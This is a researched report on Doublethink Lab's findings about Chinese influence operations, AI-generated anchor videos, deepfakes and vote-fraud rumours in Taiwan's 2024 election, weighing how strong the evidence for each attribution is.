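# Doublethink Lab's findings on Chinese influence and AI content in Taiwan's 2024 election

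## Doublethink Lab and its monitoring of the 2024 election

Taiwan held presidential and legislative elections on 13 January 2024. Lai Ching-te of the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), in government since 2016, won the three-way presidential race with 40.1% of the vote. Hou Yu-ih of the Kuomintang (KMT), which favors closer ties with China, took 33.5%, and Ko Wen-je of the younger Taiwan People's Party (TPP) took 26.5%. The DPP became the first party to win three presidential elections in a row since direct voting began in 1996. But its share of the presidential vote fell from the 57.1% that Lai's predecessor, Tsai Ing-wen, won in 2020, and it lost its majority in the legislature. The People's Republic of China (PRC), which the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) governs, claims Taiwan as its territory and regards the DPP as separatist.

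Doublethink Lab (台灣民主實驗室) is a civil society group that studies how the PRC tries to shape opinion in other countries. It says it was founded in Taipei in September 2019. It was part of a wave of Taiwanese groups that formed after the alarms of 2018, which *From Taipei to Brussels* (Ferenczy and Lau) recounts. In September 2018, reports from the PRC claimed that China had rescued Chinese travelers during a typhoon in Japan while Taiwan left its own tourists stranded. The Taiwan FactCheck Center found the rescue story false. Su Chii-cherng, a Taiwanese diplomat in Japan, died by suicide after the public backlash. Wu Min Hsuan, the Lab's co-founder and chief executive, came to the subject from civic technology. *Fighting Chinese Disinfo with Doublethink Lab* (Stempeck, 2023), which draws on interviews from mid-2022, describes the group as less concerned with whether a post is true than with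 who is spreading it and how those accounts behave. CNA's *Suspected China-linked Threads accounts targeted Taiwan polls with thousands of posts* (2026) covers the Lab's more recent findings on the 2026 local elections.

### Funding and independence

At least two foreign funders of Doublethink Lab are on record. Niven (2024), writing as the Lab's head of research, says in *Stronger Together* that European Union money has supported its regional coalition of experts and their shared database of incidents. The Foundation to Promote Open Society, part of the philanthropic network that George Soros founded, gave the Lab $499,880 in 2022, according to InfluenceWatch's *Doublethink Lab*, which cites the foundation's tax return. These two records are not a full donor list, and they don't show how much of the Lab's budget comes from governments, including Taiwan's.

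InfluenceWatch, a project of the conservative Capital Research Center in Washington, accuses the Lab of advocating censorship, pointing to the advice on countering disinformation that the Lab and a partner publish for online platforms. The profile misspells Wu's name and says he has a second career teaching linguistics at an American university, apparently confusing him with someone else. These errors do not affect the grant figure. Niven does not reply to the accusation directly, but his explanation of the Lab's approach addresses it. The Lab works with the concept of foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI), meaning deceptive or coordinated efforts by a foreign actor to shape what people in another country believe. The European definition that Niven adopts is based on manipulative behavior rather than content, so people who disagree about a political opinion can still agree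 that a network of fake accounts is a problem. This is a fair defense of the principle, but the Lab may not always keep to it, since part of its method classifies what posts say.

The more serious question about the Lab's independence concerns Puma Shen, a criminologist who led it for years and is now a DPP politician. Taipei Times (2020) described him as head of the group when he presented its annual report, and USCC's *Puma Shen Bio* (2023), prepared for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, lists him as chairman. In November 2023 the DPP placed him near the top of its at-large list, whose candidates win seats through the party vote (Chen and Pan, *DPP unveils legislator-at-large list, with Kuma Academy's Puma Shen*). The Lab announced on 16 November that Shen had resigned as its unpaid chairperson to run for office, and he entered the legislature in February 2024. By 2026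 he was the DPP's candidate for mayor of Taipei (Chew, *Tackling doubt and distrust*, 2026), a race he lost. An undated Jamestown Foundation author page, *Puma Shen (沈伯洋)*, still lists him as both legislator and chairperson, but it is probably out of date given the resignation notice.

The resignation put formal distance between the Lab and the party, but it came more than six weeks into the election monitoring and some months after the Lab had begun assembling partners for it. A future DPP legislator therefore chaired the organization while the project took shape. Lab staff have since taken public positions on party disputes. Niven (2024), in *How Taiwan Should Combat China's Information War*, accused the KMT and TPP of passing a bill on legislative powers "in flagrant violation of standard democratic processes." But the Lab has also published results unfavorable to the DPP, including a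 pre-election voter survey in which more respondents named the DPP than China as a source of false information. Shen's career is a good reason to ask for the evidence behind each finding, but it does not show that any of them is wrong.

### How the monitoring worked

The Lab published its full findings in August 2024 under the title *Artificial Multiverse*. This report takes the findings from articles by Lab staff and from press and think-tank accounts, not directly from that document.

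Since 2020 the Lab has run a project called the Monitoring Hub, in which fact-checkers, researchers and other civil society groups share what they observe. About six months before the 2024 vote, it organized its second election coalition, following one for the 2022 local elections. Niven describes this coalition, which also included cybersecurity experts and academics, as mainly a way to share information.

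Ferenczy, who teaches at a Taiwanese university, and Lau, who works at the Lab, write that the Hub monitored social media daily from 1 October 2023 to 31 January 2024. The platforms included Facebook, Instagram, the Taiwanese discussion forums PTT and Dcard, and the mainland Chinese services Weibo and Xiaohongshu. Analysts searched publicly available material for four signs of FIMI. They then checked whether the material had come from abroad or been coordinated from there, and whether the people involved had ties to PRC bodies. The Lab could also report suspected violations of platform rules directly to Meta, Facebook's owner. Niven credits this channel with the removal of a Cambodia-based network of fake accounts that had tried to undermine trust in politicians before the vote.

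False information about the election or current events has limits as a sign, although it sounds like the most solid one. A fact-check can establish that a claim is wrong, but not who wrote it first or whether that person knew it was wrong. A false claim looks the same whether it came from a voter who misread a news story or from a propaganda office. Searching only for falsehoods also misses a good deal, since Niven points out that authoritarian governments are moving toward unverifiable conspiracy theories and true information stripped of its context.

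The Hub also looked for narratives that match PRC messaging. Analysts can use a match to see whose interest a post serves and decide where to look next, but it is not evidence of origin. Many Taiwanese distrust the United States, or blame the DPP for tension with Beijing, without prompting from abroad. GMF's *Election Interference and Information Manipulation* notes, in its account of a Washington roundtable with the Lab and three other Taiwanese groups, that KMT candidates campaigned on the idea that the DPP brings instability. The Lab also saw foreign actors picking out and spreading lines that Taiwanese politicians and pundits had already used, according to Pardafas' *China Intensifies Disinformation Campaign Against Taiwan, Employing Diverse Tactics*, a news item on the Lab's early findings.

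Data pointing to suspected PRC actors is stronger evidence because it shows that a particular outlet or account spread the material, though not that the outlet or account created it. "Suspected" also covers a wide range of confidence. Nobody disputes who controls a Chinese party newspaper, but an anonymous account may look Chinese only because it uses the simplified characters of the mainland instead of the traditional characters usual in Taiwan. Niven observes that some young Taiwanese now write in simplified characters too, which makes this clue less reliable.

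Coordinated inauthentic behavior is the use of accounts that hide who runs them and act together to make a message look popular. Good evidence of it establishes deception, which content analysis cannot do, but does not identify who paid for the network. Niven describes an influence-for-hire industry that sells to companies, political clients and authoritarian states, so tracing a network to Cambodia, for example, does not reveal the customer. Generative AI also makes coordination harder to spot. Researchers used to find waves of accounts pasting identical text, but bots can now word each post differently while pushing the same story.

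Attribution, a judgment about who is behind a message or a network, therefore needs several of these signs together, and preferably private data from the platforms, such as the internet addresses from which users log in. Outside researchers mostly do not see this data. Stempeck reports that Wu's team also found it difficult to prove state funding of influencers, because those who repeat Beijing's line may be rewarded with an advertising deal with a Chinese businessman or a sudden burst of traffic, without ever having been hired.

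### Five themes

The Hub sorted the narratives it collected into five themes: weak governance; defense and the Taiwan Strait conflict; cross-Strait and diplomatic relations; controversies over parties and politicians; and problems with democratic procedures. Ferenczy and Lau see two purposes across these themes, to discredit the DPP with the public and to stir up hostility toward it. Niven's account of how such campaigns persuade helps explain why the narratives were sorted. He distinguishes single stories from the "deep narratives" they reinforce. One report of a corrupt official changes few minds, but a steady supply of them may convince people that their government is corrupt by nature.

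Ferenczy and Lau do not illustrate every theme they name, but Niven's list of narratives that the Lab had seen the CCP pushing in Taiwan includes two that fit. One, on weak governance, is the claim that the government favors certain companies and supplies the public with contaminated eggs and substandard vaccines. The other, on defense, is the claim that the government's policy uses the young generation as a "sacrificial lamb."

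The diplomatic relations category includes much of what researchers call US skepticism, narratives that the United States is unreliable, exploits Taiwan or is pushing it into war. The last of these could equally fit under defense, since the categories overlap. Pardafas gives a cross-Strait example. After reports that Beijing had pressed the Taiwanese rock band Mayday to make pro-China statements, fabricated stories accused the DPP of starting the rumor. The same article mentions rumors that a prominent DPP figure had illegitimate children. These belong with the controversies over politicians, as does the "Secret History" of Tsai Ing-wen, an e-book that AI-generated videos helped to spread. On democratic procedures, GMF describes rumors of stuffed ballot boxes and disappearing ink that would spoil votes, but it does not attribute that finding to the Lab or any other single group.

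Several of these stories build on issues that Taiwanese voters were already arguing about. Wages, living costs and housing mattered more in the 2024 campaign than in the previous two, and voters in any democracy criticize the governing party over such issues. Counting the posts that fall under "weak governance" would therefore be a poor way to measure how much of the criticism was foreign, which requires tracing individual stories from their beginning.

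### The Indian migrant workers

In late September 2023, news broke that Taiwan and India might agree to bring up to 100,000 Indian workers to Taiwan to relieve a labor shortage. Taiwanese media and forums soon turned this into a claim that 100,000 Indians were about to arrive all at once. Posts called India a country of sexual assault and warned that Taiwan would become unsafe. GMF says the campaign followed a signed memorandum. But Ferenczy and Lau, whose account is more detailed, mention only a potential agreement, and a Radio Free Asia post from 12 November 2023 still referred to negotiations.

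The case shows all four signs, though some more clearly than others. The false information is easy to identify, because "up to 100,000" had become 100,000 all at once. However, the story grew out of a real policy proposal and circulated in Taiwanese media and on Taiwanese forums. It suited Beijing, since it set voters against the DPP government and threatened to damage relations between Taiwan and India, but fear of migrants can arise without foreign influence.

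Some of the evidence of PRC involvement comes from Fujian Daily, a newspaper in the Chinese province that faces Taiwan. It reproduced Taiwanese social media posts under headlines about the dissatisfaction that the plan was causing on the island. This is well-documented amplification by a PRC outlet, but the posts it quoted were already on Taiwanese platforms. A cluster of fake accounts also replied to Radio Free Asia's post on X about the labor talks, leaving similar comments against the Indian workers and in favor of economic cooperation with China. Many posed as Taiwanese users yet wrote in simplified characters. One such account might belong to anybody, but a group of them posing the same way and repeating the same message under one post is much harder to explain as ordinary opinion. Even so, these accounts are evidence only about replies to one broadcaster on X, and the dispute was much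 wider.

Within about a month the argument had moved offline, with a small number of protesters rallying in Taipei in early December under the slogan "123 Don't Come, India." The Lab and others drew attention to the event because online agitation rarely turns into offline action in Taiwan. Ferenczy and Lau stress that it is difficult to attribute either the online or the offline activity to PRC actors, and they refer to "suspected PRC-aligned actors" exploiting a controversy.

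Niven makes a firmer claim, calling the episode a covert campaign in which "malign actors" tried to start an astroturf protest, one staged to look like a grassroots movement. He adds that the coalition caught it before it broke out of its echo chambers in either country, and that a media partner warned the Indian public. That success is hard to reconcile with the protest itself, since Niven counts moving from online to offline among the ways manipulation makes an impact. He may mean that turnout was small. On the evidence described, Ferenczy and Lau's interpretation is more convincing. PRC media and inauthentic accounts amplified the anger over Indian workers, but nothing in either source shows that they created it or organized the march.

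### What changed after 2022

In that case, Taiwanese posts came first and a PRC outlet followed, which is the pattern the Lab reported for the election as a whole. According to GMF's summary of the comparison with 2022, the largest campaigns around the 2024 vote relied more on unofficial accounts to create a false appearance of support. Official PRC voices commonly amplified what anonymous accounts or pro-KMT Taiwanese media had already published. GMF suggests that the PRC likely uses unofficial voices because they are more persuasive and let the state deny any connection to an obvious lie.

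Niven sees the same development over a longer period. Over about five years, he says, the CCP came to rely on local proxies and allies to start stories before stepping in as a "super-amplifier." In his example, from early 2023, a pro-China influencer in Taiwan posted on Facebook that President Biden had a plan for "the destruction of Taiwan," a claim Russian state media had invented. Wang Yi, then the CCP's top foreign affairs official, raised the claim at a press conference. It then reached Taiwan's mainstream media, and the government had to respond.

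The comparison calls for caution because the 2022 vote was for local offices and the 2024 vote was for the presidency, so the stakes for Beijing were different. The 2022 coalition was also the Lab's first. Part of the change could reflect the different kind of election, or analysts' improved ability to find unofficial accounts. If the Lab is right, though, its task has become harder. State media can be identified as the source of a story, but a local influencer who starts a rumor may be a paid agent, an opportunist or a sincere believer, and analysts can't tell which from the post alone. In *Stronger Together*, Niven concludes that researchers need to study the business of influencers and work with investigative journalists who can trace connections offline.

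Jerry Yu, a senior analyst at the Lab, identified a second change within the campaign. At a press conference on 19 January 2024, which Taiwan News covered, he called December a turning point. He said the people behind the campaign waited until disputes had broken out before putting out false stories about Tsai's supposed secret history. Pardafas describes a similar sequence. At first, PRC-controlled outlets and accounts mostly played up existing disputes in Taiwan, as they had since 2022. Outright fabrication followed nearer the vote, with large numbers of false accounts and generative AI. Yu's dating fits the appearance of the "Secret History" that month, but it rests on the Lab's reading of a few prominent stories, and he acknowledged at the same event that manipulation is hard to distinguish from real public opinion.

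In mid-2022 Wu, the Lab's chief executive, told Stempeck that he doubted authoritarian governments would use AI for their content, because they insist on controlling the message from the top. Eighteen months later Yu told reporters that generative AI was "changing the landscape."

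## Investigations of AI-generated videos

The Lab's most detailed case of AI use in the campaign concerns the "Secret History of Tsai Ing-wen," an e-book of about 100,000 words that spread across social media, video platforms and forums. It mixes facts with political rumors, accuses Tsai of moral corruption and claims she gained power through sexual promiscuity. Tsai was not on the ballot, and Ferenczy and Lau, who summarize the Lab's research, think the aim was to hurt the DPP through her. The author used the pseudonym Lin Leshu, and nobody has publicly identified the person or group behind it.

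### The e-book

Throughout the book, the Lab found errors typical of software that converts simplified characters into traditional ones. One simplified character can correspond to several traditional characters, and a converter sometimes picks the wrong one. A Taiwanese author typing in traditional characters would be unlikely to make the same mistakes. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, reported in *As Taiwan voted, Beijing spammed AI avatars, faked paternity tests* (2024) that someone had stripped most of the file's metadata, but enough remained to show that the file came from WPS, a Chinese word processor that ASPI says is common only in mainland China. The errors and the metadata suggest a mainland author or editor, but they don't show who commissioned the text.

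It is less clear when the book first appeared. Ferenczy and Lau say it surfaced in December 2023, and Li (2024) dates it to late 2023 in *Seeing is not believing (part II)*, an analysis for the Taiwan FactCheck Center. But the upload record for *蔡英文秘史* (2024) on Zenodo, an open repository for research files, is dated 2 January 2024, and ASPI treats this as the original upload. A few copies may have circulated earlier. ASPI dates the flood of posts on X, Facebook, Reddit, WeChat and TikTok from 2 January, so the main push came in the last eleven days before the vote, somewhat later than the December turning point Yu described.

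Ferenczy and Lau report that the 318-page political tract was downloaded more than 27,000 times. That is a lot for a tract of that length, but people who downloaded it did not necessarily read it, and some downloads may have been automatic because the operation used bots.

GMF calls the e-book itself AI-generated, but it gives no evidence for this, and neither the Lab's account nor ASPI's supports it. The conversion errors don't show whether AI wrote the book, because a person or a language model could have written the simplified Chinese draft. Investigators have documented the use of AI in the videos, but the claim about the book remains unproven.

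### From text to video

Niven told Foreign Policy that nobody in the age of social media reads a book that arrives as spam. He saw the book instead as "a script for generative AI videos," according to *Lessons from Taiwan's Resistance to an Election Disinformation Wave*, an article from GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. Presenters in the videos could also cite the book to pass off rumors as the findings of a published work.

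The tools that investigators identified suggest a short production process. An operator takes a passage from the book as a script, and a speech program reads it aloud. Avatar software then generates a virtual anchor, a presenter whose lips move with the voice. The operator assembles the clip in an editing app and passes it on for posting from fake accounts. To make another version, the operator only has to change the passage, the face or the language.

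The Lab counted more than 20 versions, which it says came from CapCut, a video app made by TikTok's owner, ByteDance. One had an anchor speaking Cantonese, which few people in Taiwan speak, so the operators may also have wanted viewers in Hong Kong or overseas. ASPI found that the operators used other tools too. At least one video used a presenter available only to paying customers of D-ID, an American avatar company, and another appeared to come from Weta365, an app by the Chinese firm Mobvoi. Newsweek Japan's *China is posting fake videos of president* collects posts that quote the original Taipei Times story and mention hosts who looked like newscasters, foreigners and Santa Claus.

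Austin Wang, a Taiwanese political scientist in the United States, drew attention to the YouTube uploads on the morning of 9 January. Taiwan AI Labs, a research group that uses AI to detect disinformation, found in its *2024 Taiwan Presidential Election Information Manipulation AI Observation Report* (2024) that most of the accounts were created between 5 and 8 January and had posted only "Secret History" videos. This is good evidence of coordination, because ordinary users do not behave like this.

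ASPI counted at least 490 videos on YouTube between 4 and 10 January, before the platform suspended the channels. Google, which owns YouTube, refers to thousands of videos and comments. These totals are compatible with the Lab's figure of more than 20, because the Lab counted versions, ASPI counted uploads and Google included comments.

### Who was behind the videos

The Lab did not name an organization responsible. It saw signs of PRC involvement in the conversion errors and observed coordinated bots on Facebook, X, YouTube and TikTok, but state media and the other usual propaganda outlets did not promote the book. By contrast, Fujian Daily had openly joined in the dispute over Indian workers. The silence from state media is consistent with Beijing either wanting to deny involvement or having no part in it.

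ASPI went further and judged the operation likely linked to Spamouflage, a large, long-running network of fake accounts that researchers connect to the Chinese state. Operators linked to Spamouflage had previously used Zenodo to post a document claiming that Covid-19 came from the United States. Some accounts attacking Lai and his running mate, Hsiao Bi-khim, had also taken part in earlier Spamouflage campaigns against Chinese dissidents. ASPI adds that these accounts tended to post between 9am and 9pm, Beijing business hours, but this is weak evidence because Taiwan is in the same time zone. The account histories are much stronger evidence, but ASPI does not say how many of the accounts that attacked Lai and Hsiao also promoted the book.

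Google and Microsoft reached the same conclusion. Google, which has the private account data as YouTube's owner, attributes the YouTube campaign to Dragonbridge, another name for Spamouflage. Taipei Times (2024) reported in April that Microsoft had found the group highly active during the election. Microsoft called this the first attempt it had seen by a state-backed entity to influence a foreign election with AI-made content. Outsiders can't fully check these attributions because, as ASPI complains, researchers have no access to archives of the accounts that platforms remove. But ASPI and both companies name the same network, so Spamouflage is the best-supported attribution.

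Daily Maverick's *China may be behind fake videos of Taiwan's leader, report says* (2024), a Bloomberg story, relays the Taipei Times' account of claims by an unnamed Taiwanese security official. The official said the videos and their spread bore the "characteristic traits" of an operation by China's Ministry of State Security, its civilian intelligence service, and that the videos contained phrases Taiwanese people do not routinely use. Bloomberg's reporters saw some of the videos and confirmed that they made false claims about Tsai's personal life, but the story gives no independent evidence of the ministry's involvement.

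Odd vocabulary can suggest that a writer is from the mainland, but it cannot identify the writer's employer. ASPI says Spamouflage is linked to Chinese law enforcement and coordinates with the foreign ministry and the United Front Work Department, the party body that cultivates allies outside the CCP. The official and ASPI may both be partly right if several agencies cooperated, but the case for the Ministry of State Security's involvement rests on one anonymous person's description.

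### Deepfakes and cheapfakes

Most of the AI-made virtual anchors were not deepfakes in the narrow sense of media that falsely show a real person saying or doing something, but researchers found some of those too. In August 2023 news organizations received by email a 58-second recording in which the TPP's Ko Wen-je appeared to accuse Lai of embezzlement. The TPP immediately called it fake, but outside experts could not say for certain. Hung, Fu and colleagues report in *AI Disinformation Attacks and Taiwan's Responses during the 2024 Presidential Election* that Taiwan's Investigation Bureau declared the recording highly likely to be a deepfake nine days after the email. In November, police reached a similar judgment about videos in which Tsai seemed to advertise cryptocurrency investments. The Japan Times (2023) reported that police suspected Chinese agents might be responsible, partly because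 the videos used a term common in China. Since the videos promoted investments, ordinary scammers could just as well have made them.

Li describes two further examples from the final weeks. In one, Lai appeared to call himself "immoral Lai" and admit that the DPP was full of scandals. The remark was absurd enough to arouse suspicion, and forensic experts confirmed that the voice was synthetic. The other, which was harder for Taiwanese viewers to judge, appeared to show Rob Wittman, a US congressman, endorsing Lai and Hsiao. Someone had dubbed new words over a 2022 interview with a Washington television station in which Wittman discussed sanctions on Russia. The clip probably began on a private TikTok account before reaching Reddit, Facebook and PTT. Li does not identify its maker, and its purpose is uncertain. A false endorsement might help the DPP, or it might feed the suspicion that Washington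 was choosing Taiwan's president.

Cheapfakes, which rely on ordinary editing or on real material shown out of context, were more common than deepfakes. GMF credits this finding to the Taiwan FactCheck Center. *Seeing is not believing*, the Center's review of the campaign up to mid-December, found only a few probable deepfakes that targeted candidates or showed invented events. AI videos became more frequent in the last month of the campaign. Some fakes fit both categories. In a November clip about cooperation between the KMT and TPP, somebody cut the word "no" from Lai's remarks, which reversed their meaning. The Center also heard unnatural, overlapping speech that may have come from a voice model, but the clip was misleading mainly because of the deleted word.

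A forged paternity test may have been the most successful fake of the campaign. An anonymous user posted it on a hacking forum on 7 January as proof that Lai had an illegitimate child. It had the flaws of an ordinary forgery, including misaligned figures and no conclusion in the conclusion box. ASPI attributes it to a China-based network separate from Spamouflage, and counted nearly 20,000 mentions of the supposed son by inauthentic accounts. The China Times, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported the allegation. There is no record of the virtual anchors having comparable success, although the Taiwanese press covered them as disinformation.

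In June 2023, before any of these fakes appeared, Taiwan's legislature had amended the election laws to allow up to seven years in prison for making or distributing deepfakes intended to influence a vote. Li points out that investigators would struggle to find the creators and prove their intent. The number of convictions would therefore be a poor measure of how many deepfakes circulated.

### Cost and persuasion

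Ferenczy and Lau argue that AI could influence elections by reducing the time and resources that disinformation requires. The evidence that AI saves time and resources is reasonably good. The FactCheck Center tested software available online and found that a user could make an AI film of decent quality in less than thirty minutes, without hiring a presenter or renting a studio. But this was a test by fact-checkers, and nobody outside the operation knows what it spent. Besides making the videos, the operators needed hundreds of accounts, which YouTube removed within days.

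There is much less evidence that the videos persuaded anyone. Google found "practically no engagement from organic users," meaning that real people hardly watched or commented. Google has an interest in saying that it contained the problem, and its finding covers only YouTube, while the videos also circulated on TikTok and Facebook. But Microsoft also judged that AI-made content had little effect on audiences. Still, such videos may not always fail. In late 2023, ASPI found a different set of YouTube channels that used AI voices to promote China's side in its technology rivalry with the United States and had drawn just under 120 million views. Those views don't show that anyone was persuaded, and the audience was not specifically Taiwanese.

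Wang's study of another video is the only one here that looks for a change in opinion. On 9 January, accounts on X, Facebook and TikTok released a doctored version of a Lai campaign film, with synthetic speech and lip movements that made him appear to admit to having an illegitimate child. According to the summary in the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *AI-Generated Disinformation in the 2024 Taiwan Presidential Election* (2025), supporters of Lai's opponents rated him lower afterward, but Wang found no significant effect on public opinion overall. The lower ratings are hard to attribute to AI because the forged paternity test had appeared two days earlier and the mainstream media took up the rumor on 9 and 10 January. People who already opposed Lai could have turned further against him without seeing the video.

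Persuasion may also be the wrong measure. For *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues interviewed 35 people in Taiwan, including fact-checkers, officials and researchers, between 20 December 2023 and 19 January 2024. The interviewees had expected deepfakes but saw relatively few. They worried more about distortion, the attempt to make some stories seem widespread and crowd out others. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, compared it to an attack that overloads a website with traffic. The paper treats the anchor videos as "AIPasta," mass posts that AI slightly varies. Distortion explains why someone would post hundreds of similar clips, but if almost nobody on YouTube saw the "Secret History" videos, they can't have displaced much there.

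### Evidence since the election

*Generative Propaganda* also bears on the Lab's expectation that AI would make such operations cheaper and larger. Daepp and colleagues found that AI helped propagandists evade detection, work in more languages and move from text into video. In Taiwan, fact-checking and media literacy groups had noticed content farms, sites that mass-produce articles for clicks, expanding into video. However, much of the direct testimony about how AI saves labor comes from India, where the researchers interviewed people who make political content. In Taiwan they interviewed people trying to counter it, including Niven, so the paper is not a fully independent check on the Lab. The Taiwanese interviews also took place around the election, so they can't show whether output grew afterward.

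From October 2024 the FactCheck Center saw large numbers of deepfakes of Taiwanese legislators and commentators on Douyin and TikTok, most of them combining real footage with false voices. *于北辰、王瑞德互相舉報台獨?* (馬, 2024) describes one in which a retired general seemed to promise that he would surrender if Chinese troops landed. Puma Shen, Doublethink Lab's former chairperson, was another target. Other videos then quoted the invented remarks as if they were real. These videos came much closer to the flood of deepfakes that many had expected before the 2024 vote. In 2025 the fact-checking group FactLink reported an AI-assisted influence operation against campaigners in Taiwan's recall elections (TaiwanPlus, *The Impact of AI-Generated Influence Operations on Taiwan's Democracy*). In January 2026 Taiwan's National Security Bureau described growing Chinese use of AI content and fake accounts, the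 subject of Tuan and Gorin's interview *Why AI-Generated Content Makes China's Influence Ops Harder to Spot*.

In *Artificial Applause*, Li examined a wave of AI-made YouTube videos that praised Taiwan and invented flattering news events about it. Li could not determine their purpose. A rise in AI videos is therefore a poor measure of PRC activity unless someone also traces the accounts behind them.

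The most direct evidence of AI use in a text operation came from a mistake in early 2026. Wang's research team found part of an AI prompt in a post on a Chinese content farm. The prompt was an instruction to rewrite an article in traditional characters for Taiwanese readers, in no more than 500 words. Someone deleted the line within two minutes, but it remained in the post's editing history, according to Jao (2026), in *China's Disinformation Operations in Taiwan Are Changing with AI*. The prompt shows that the farm was using AI to adapt material for Taiwan, but not how many articles it produced this way, whether anyone read them or whether a state body was involved. This use of AI also makes the Lab's clue from the "Secret History" less useful for the future, because a good language model can write directly in traditional characters and avoid the conversion errors.

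In March 2026, Meta reported removing a network from China that had routed its internet connections through Taiwan to make its accounts look local and had spent about $15,000 on advertising. Jao notes that this network still appears to have relied on manual coordination.

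## Vote-fraud claims on TikTok, Douyin and YouTube

AI played little part in the vote-fraud videos that spread around the election. Most used real footage that members of the public had filmed while election staff counted the ballots.

### Counting in public

Taiwan has no postal voting. Citizens vote in person on paper ballots, which staff count at the same polling station once voting ends. They hold up each ballot and call out the choice, while a clerk records it on a tally sheet as one stroke of the five-stroke character 正. Rival parties appoint observers, and anyone may watch and film, as Radio Free Asia's *Media Watch* explains. Each station posts its result outside, and the Central Election Commission publishes the figures online.

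Under this system, cameras record clerks marking the wrong column or adding incorrectly, and a recording that stops before the correction looks like evidence of fraud. But public counting also makes the clips fairly easy to check. The Taiwan FactCheck Center traced one clip to a polling station in Taoyuan by comparing the totals on a filmed tally sheet with the official results, and another to a station in Taichung from a banner in the background. Its reporters could then ask election officials and party observers what had happened.

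### Old rumors and new clips

About a month before the vote, the Center noticed fraud rumors multiplying and published a guide to the usual types, based on elections and referendums since 2020. Li (2024), in *Dissecting the false claims of electoral fraud*, found that nearly half of the fraud claims the Center debunked in the weeks before the vote repeated or resembled old ones. These included the claims about special ink and ballot boxes with secret openings. One recycled video showed a legislator complaining in December 2018 that staff no longer had to announce the number of ballots before counting. Officials fixed the rule starting with the 2020 elections, but viewers could easily think the requirement was still missing. According to another rumor, the United States was sending teams with "advanced technology" to alter the election commission's data.

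Shiow-Duan Hawang, a political scientist at Soochow University, told Radio Free Asia that some of this distrust goes back to the KMT's decades of martial law, when many people believed elections were rigged.

Earlier elections had produced a few claims about stuffed ballot boxes or mismatched totals, but the surge after the polls closed on 13 January was new. Many supposed eyewitness videos spread on social media that night as the candidates gave their speeches. In one, a poll worker took a stack of ballots from a large black bag. Other posts treated mistaken figures in live television coverage as proof of rigging, although the broadcasters had quickly corrected them.

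According to *2024 年臺灣與美國總統大選的不實訊息觀察* (邱, 李 and colleagues, 2025), the Center published more than thirty fact-checks on election fraud. *剖析2024年台灣總統大選選舉作票不實訊息* (李 and 何, 2024), the Chinese version of Li's analysis, sorts the claims into eight themes: opaque procedures, suspect equipment, staff adding votes, general accusations, high-tech cheating, odd figures on television, mismatched totals, and compilations of alleged fraud. It also distinguishes five techniques: misleading interpretation, fabrication, false context, altered images, and faulty logic. Most of the counting claims misrepresented real events or exaggerated faults that staff had quickly corrected.

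Outright manipulation was less common. On TikTok, somebody spliced together moments from a count so that staff seemed to be adding votes for particular candidates. The Taiwan FactCheck Center's *【2024/1/15-2024/1/21】闢謠TOP10* (2024) describes a simpler trick that needed no editing. Ko was number 1 on the presidential ballot, so when a worker called out a vote for legislative candidate number 1, a post could present it as an unrecorded vote for Ko.

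### The Hsinchu tally sheet

The most popular compilation was a YouTube video titled "If this isn't vote-rigging, what is?" It appeared on 14 January and had 2.05 million views by the end of the month. The Taiwan FactCheck Center identified 28 separate clips and images in the video and traced 16 of them.

One post showed a tally sheet with altered totals from station 256 in Hsinchu. Its caption asked whether staff had taken back 100 votes each from the DPP and the KMT only because somebody caught them. According to the city's election commission, the clerk made an addition error that gave Lai and Hou 100 extra votes each, and corrected the sheet immediately when people watching the count objected. The station's final count was 312 votes for Ko, 276 for Hou and 274 for Lai, which matches the official record.

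The image angered TPP supporters, probably because the extra votes would have given Hou 376 and Lai 374, dropping Ko from first place at the station to third. Radio Free Asia notes that the rumors about Hsinchu left out the correction. The compilation's caption did mention the correction, but it presented it as a sign of guilt and left out the clerk's addition error and the correct final count.

A station in Taipei made almost the same error, first recording 476 votes for Lai and 344 for Hou instead of 376 and 244. People looking for votes stolen from Ko had gathered these clips and had little reason to send in mistakes that helped him, so two mistakes of exactly 100 votes for both of his rivals may not be a pattern. There were also mistakes in Ko's favor, such as at a station in Tainan where members of the public complained that he and Hou had received too many marks.

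In two of the 16 traced cases, people mistook the base panel of a ballot box for a hidden compartment. The Center classed the other 14 as flaws in the counting. It concluded that staff had corrected all the errors on the spot, but its own notes on two cases don't fully fit that conclusion. In Nantou, staff sorted party-list ballots into piles before recording them, instead of reading out each one, and the county commission admitted that this broke the rules. In New Taipei, the station's staff missed a copying error in the TPP's party-list vote, which the city's election commission later noticed. Neither case is evidence of fraud. The other 12 clips were too short or vague to trace, so what happened in them is less certain.

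### How the clips spread

Li identifies YouTube and TikTok as the main platforms for the vote-fraud claims, from which users forwarded videos to Facebook and the messaging app LINE. The Taiwan Information Environment Research Center (IORG), a civil society group that uses online data to study Chinese influence, counted more videos alleging fraud, and more views of them, on TikTok than on YouTube.

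On election night Alisasa, an internet celebrity who supported Ko, posted several of the clips on Instagram and accused the election authorities of fraud. A Taipei Times editorial says she took them from platforms such as Douyin, ByteDance's short-video app for mainland China, and TikTok, its counterpart for the rest of the world. 馬 (2024) reports in *社群時代網紅助攻假訊息* that an editor at the FactCheck Center later said her posts had greatly increased the rumors' reach. After the Center debunked the claims, Alisasa deleted the posts and apologized for her "bad choice of words." In May 2024 a court decided not to punish her, according to a news report that 邱 and colleagues cite.

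On polling day, hackers broke into the websites of two Taiwanese media outlets and planted a false story about a stabbing at a polling station in Tainan. Fake accounts pushed it heavily on Facebook, but the Taiwan FactCheck Center found that it reached few people. Alisasa's followers, by contrast, were real, which probably helped the fraud clips more than a network of fake accounts would have.

The big YouTube compilation came from another Taiwanese influencer, known as Bit King. *2024國民黨、民進黨作票證據大集合,請大家轉傳*, a record on the crowdsourced fact-checking site Cofacts, preserves the video's description. The description credits members of a vote-watching group with the clips, asks viewers for donations and encourages them to watch the advertisements. Some of the spread therefore has an ordinary domestic explanation, whether the people involved wanted money, believed the claims or both.

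### What the Lab found

Doublethink Lab's clearest evidence about fraud claims comes from before the vote. Yang Shun-ching, who leads its intelligence analysis team, described it at a fact-checking workshop in July 2024. Several TikTok accounts had opened their videos with the same line, roughly "I was just shocked by something I saw," then discussed earlier vote counts and hinted that the coming election would be rigged. According to 馬's account, Yang said that people don't normally express opinions this way and that the creators seemed to be following instructions.

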